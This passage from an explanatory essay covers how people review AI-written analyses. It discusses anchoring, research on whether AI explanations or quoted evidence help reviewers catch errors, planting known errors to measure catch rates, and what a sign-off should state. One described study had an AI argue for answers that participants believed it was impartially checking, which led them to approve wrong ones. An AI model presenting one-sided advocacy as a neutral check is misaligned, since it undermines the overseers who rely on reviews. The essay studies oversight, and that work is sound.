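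The analyst may also have good reasons to change her mind, for example if the AI's code shows her that she counted returned goods as sales. She could record the change the way the FBI requires its fingerprint examiners to. They must mark the features of a crime-scene print before looking at any suspect's print, and mark any features they notice afterwards on a second photograph, so that anyone who reviews the file later can see which observations came first. The FBI laboratory introduced this separation because examiners in the Mayfield case had let what they saw in his print affect how they read the blurred crime-scene print.

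A reviewer can commit first without doing the whole analysis. Before opening the discount report, the analyst could have spent a few minutes writing down how many customers each group should contain and how to treat those who bought nothing. She would have written "1,000 and 1,000", and the 300 and 400 in the AI's calculation would then have been hard to overlook. Nobody has tested this shortcut on AI-written analyses, and it would catch only the problems her list covered.

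Medical researchers have long used a version of the full procedure for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Two people commonly assess each study separately and then compare their answers. An AI can replace one of them. The comparison is informative as long as the person finishes before seeing the AI's assessment, but a badly written study can mislead both into agreeing on the wrong answer.

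### What should the reviewer have in front of her?

Working separately is often impractical for reviewers, so software designers try to make the AI's answers quicker to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this. They showed 162 members of the American public answers, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

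Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences weren't statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy and speed would probably choose the AI's explanation, since it was the fastest. The approval rates below are calculated from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

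| What people could see | Time per answer | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after approval, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 3.5 | 96.9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 4.4 | 97.5% |
| An AI's explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 93.7% |

People who had the AI's explanation approved nearly all the correct answers and most of the wrong ones. People who had the three paragraphs rejected more correct answers, which someone then has to recheck, but their approvals were the strongest evidence that an answer was correct. Approvals from people who had the full article were slightly weaker evidence, though the estimates are too rough to rank those two groups with confidence.

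The explanation also made people trust the AI whose work they were checking more than the other groups did, although they trusted the explanation itself no more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs. Participants had been told that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway, but people were mostly reading a one-sided argument that they believed was an impartial check. Although analysts write their own requests, they are in a similar position when they ask a chatbot to explain why a report is right.

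*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. When a person doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can give the other side a default judgment, but somebody should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The study audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, and in 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented any judgment. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, in files that average 55 pages.

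Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that reports whether each requirement is met, gives a reason, and links to the passages it relied on. The software picks out quotations, confirms that they appear in the files, and then writes its explanation from them. The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly gave half of them access to the assistant. Those with access were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6%, and took 25.9% less time.

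### Why did one AI help and the other mislead?

The quotations are the obvious reason. A student who reads that the last payment was on December 4, 2022 can click to see the date in the complaint itself. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's explanation couldn't open the article, so they could judge the explanation only by whether it sounded right. The court assistant also recommended an answer, which suggests that a recommendation does less harm when the evidence is one click away.

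However, Worledge and colleagues didn't test a version of the assistant without quotations, so we can't tell how much the quotations contributed. The court assistant was also more accurate than the AI in the other experiment, which was right 70% of the time. It was right on 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, and beat the unaided students on all seven requirements. On average, a student who copied every recommendation would have scored about 4.3 points higher than the unaided group, while the students who used the assistant scored 5.3 points higher. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from deferring to the assistant, and perhaps a point of it from correcting the assistant's mistakes.

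The results are also more alike than they look, because in both studies the people with an AI's recommendation did worse on the items where the AI was wrong. Law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but on most requirements they did slightly worse on those cases than students who worked without it. The differences were only a few cases per requirement. For the people being sued, the assistant is clearly an improvement, since more of the decisions are right. The overall accuracy figure is much less informative for a judge who already has the assistant's recommendation and wants to know what the student's agreement adds.

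The assistant's effect also depended on the task. It reduced errors most, by 47% to 62%, on requirements that involved finding a date, an address or an amount somewhere in the file. Such details are hard to find but easy to confirm. It made almost no difference to accuracy on whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. Irons and colleagues also found that the kind of help hardly affected accuracy on short factual answers. On lists and summaries, however, people with the AI's explanation did significantly worse than people with the whole article, and those with the three paragraphs may also have done somewhat worse.

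A summary can be wrong because of what it leaves out, and an aid that finds support for an answer is poorly suited to revealing omissions. If the retailer's AI had linked its 25% to the relevant rows in the database, the analyst would have seen 300 buyers in one group and 400 in the other, all of them real. A more useful aid would have shown the number of customers on the mailing list next to the number included in the calculation. Whoever decides what the reviewer sees has to think first about how this kind of work goes wrong.

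### Testing reviewers with known errors

The retailer can find out whether any of these arrangements works by planting mistakes. It takes some analyses that it knows to be correct, puts an error into some of them, and mixes both kinds into the analyst's ordinary work. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* describes the forensic equivalent, called a black-box study because researchers measure how often examiners are right without needing to know how they decide. The likelihood ratio of the analyst's approval is then roughly

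$$\frac{\text{share of known-correct items she approves}}{\text{share of seeded errors she approves}}$$

If a reviewer approves 95 of 100 correct analyses and 4 of 20 analyses with seeded errors, the ratio of her approval rates is 95% divided by 20%, or 4.75. If she can answer "not sure", that counts as not approving, whether the analysis is correct or wrong.

Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate. Someone who catches 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate between about 58% and 92%, which puts the ratio between about 2.3 and 12, even if the 95% is exact. With 160 caught out of 200, the ratio's range narrows to between about 3.6 and 6.3. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a reviewer catches every error, because someone who misses one in seven still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

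In *EduPanel*, the experiment with teaching videos, experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, and they caught larger errors more often. On a rating scale from 1 to 5, they caught 29% of the planted changes of two points, 41% of the changes of three and 55% of the changes of four. If they approved 90% of correct ratings, they were about 1.3 times as likely to approve a correct rating as one that was off by two points, and twice as likely to approve a correct rating as one that was off by four. The same experts would have had a different overall catch rate if the mix of error sizes had been different.

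Researchers also have to measure the right response. The experts scored every video before they saw the AI's rating. They then revised 21% of their own scores where the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. The small gap between these rates is poor evidence that the experts could barely tell the difference, because an expert who sees that the AI is wrong has no reason to change her own score if it was right. Her stated disagreement with the AI is the better measure here. In an office, however, an analyst may notice something odd and click "Approve" anyway, so the test has to count the clicks, which are what the manager relies on.

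### When the planted errors are too easy

Firearms examiners regularly take commercial proficiency tests, and Scurich and Albright report that error rates are usually 1% or less. The testing company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In a 2023 test, examiners had to say whether each of four bullets came from a particular gun. None of the bullets did, and one was from an obviously different type of gun. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false identifications. A court that had heard about the usual results would have had a very different idea of how reliable examiners are.

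The planted errors in *EduPanel* were harder than that, but they still weren't a fair sample of possible errors. Each was off by at least two points, and the researchers removed any that an expert couldn't have detected from the video alone. One biology video in the study put the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of the cell cycle. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. An AI mistake that took the same knowledge to detect might have got past all of them, and testing them with the planted errors could not have revealed this weakness.

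The biggest risk for the retailer is that its seeds contain a different mix of errors from the AI's real work. Suppose 90 of 100 seeds have broken calculations, which are easy to manufacture, and the other 10 answer the wrong question. The analyst approves 5% of the first kind and 80% of the second, so she would approve 12.5% of the seeds, which gives a ratio of 7.6. Her ratio was only about 1.5 on the real errors of the retailer's better AI, which rarely gets a calculation wrong. The retailer can correct for this by measuring her catch rate separately for each kind of error, then weighting the results by how often the AI makes each kind.

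A quick way to produce the errors is to ask an AI for them, as Irons and colleagues did by requesting answers that were "plausible but incorrect". A researcher then edited these to match the correct answers in format and detail, so that nobody could spot them by their style. Errors written on request may still differ from an AI's unintentional ones. The best errors to plant are probably those that the AI under review made in earlier work and somebody later found, though these may be easier to find than the ones that were missed.

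How often the seeds appear also affects the result. Some examiners in the 2023 test said afterwards that they had assumed at least one bullet had to match. Reviewers who know that a third of the items are wrong will also look harder than usual, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that they will find more. Seeds should therefore be uncommon and unannounced, which means that a good estimate can take months. Every seed also takes some of the reviewer's time, and somebody must make sure that none of them gets into real use. The FBI originally planned to include decoy prints in its blind verifications, but staff found realistic ones difficult and slow to create, and the laboratory gave up the idea.

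People can only plant kinds of error they have thought of, so nobody would have planted the missing-customers mistake before someone noticed it. To find errors nobody has thought of, the retailer could pick a few approved analyses at random and have someone redo them from the original question, without seeing the AI's report or the approval. This takes a lot of work, and if only 2% of approved analyses are wrong, 50 audits would turn up one error on average. But the audits can reveal new kinds of error, which the retailer can then plant in later tests.

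### What a useful sign-off would contain

Suppose the AI corrects the discount report, so that it now says the offer didn't raise average spending, and the analyst approves it. Instead of "Approved", the manager could receive this:

> Before opening the report, I calculated average spending per customer from the sales database and the mailing list, counting people who bought nothing as zero. I got $15 with the offer and $16 without it, the same figures as the report. I did not check whether the two groups were similar before the offer, or whether the database includes sales in shops. A second AI system read the code and raised two objections. I looked into both, and neither affects the result. In this year's tests I rejected 31 of 40 analyses with known errors and approved 57 of 60 correct ones.

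The manager can work out a likelihood ratio from the last sentence. She approved 95% of the correct analyses and 22.5% of the errors, so the ratio is about 4.2 and her approval raises his confidence from 90% to about 97.4%. He can learn from the rest of the statement where that figure might be unreliable. If most of the errors in the tests were in the code, her record is weak evidence about whether the groups were comparable. If the retailer sent the email only to customers who hadn't bought anything for a year, for example, the comparison would be worthless however carefully she had calculated the averages. He knows to ask the marketing department about that only because she told him what she left out.

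She says she did the calculation first, which makes her agreement harder to attribute to anchoring. She also makes clear that the second AI gave a verdict and raised objections for her to investigate.

Some fields already require parts of this. The FBI's examiners must keep notes and marked photographs that would allow a colleague to evaluate and repeat the examination. When they declare a difficult match, they must explain any apparent differences between the prints. In medicine, a joint statement from Cochrane and other organisations that produce systematic reviews (Flemyng, 2025) requires authors to report fully any use of AI "that makes or suggests judgements". Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* calls for disclosure and a brief justification when a tool is acceptable for use, and for additional verification or validation when a promising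 tool still has gaps in its evidence. None of these rules calls for the reviewer's measured catch rate, which is the hardest item to produce and the hardest for a reader to guess.

The statement is the analyst's own testimony, and she could exaggerate. The retailer can support some of it with records, such as a copy of her calculation time-stamped before she opened the report. Someone else should run the tests and keep the scores, since a reviewer who chose her own seeded errors could pick easy ones.

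A longer statement also takes time to write and read, and the manager may skip to the word "approve". In the auditing experiments, readers who had a written account of a weaker check still trusted the result too much. In one experiment, they could tell a weaker check from a stronger one only when the report spelled out the contrast. The retailer should therefore put a note of what the analyst didn't check right beside the approval. For a routine report, it could shorten the statement to two lines, one for what she checked and one for what she didn't, and keep her test results on a page the manager can look up.
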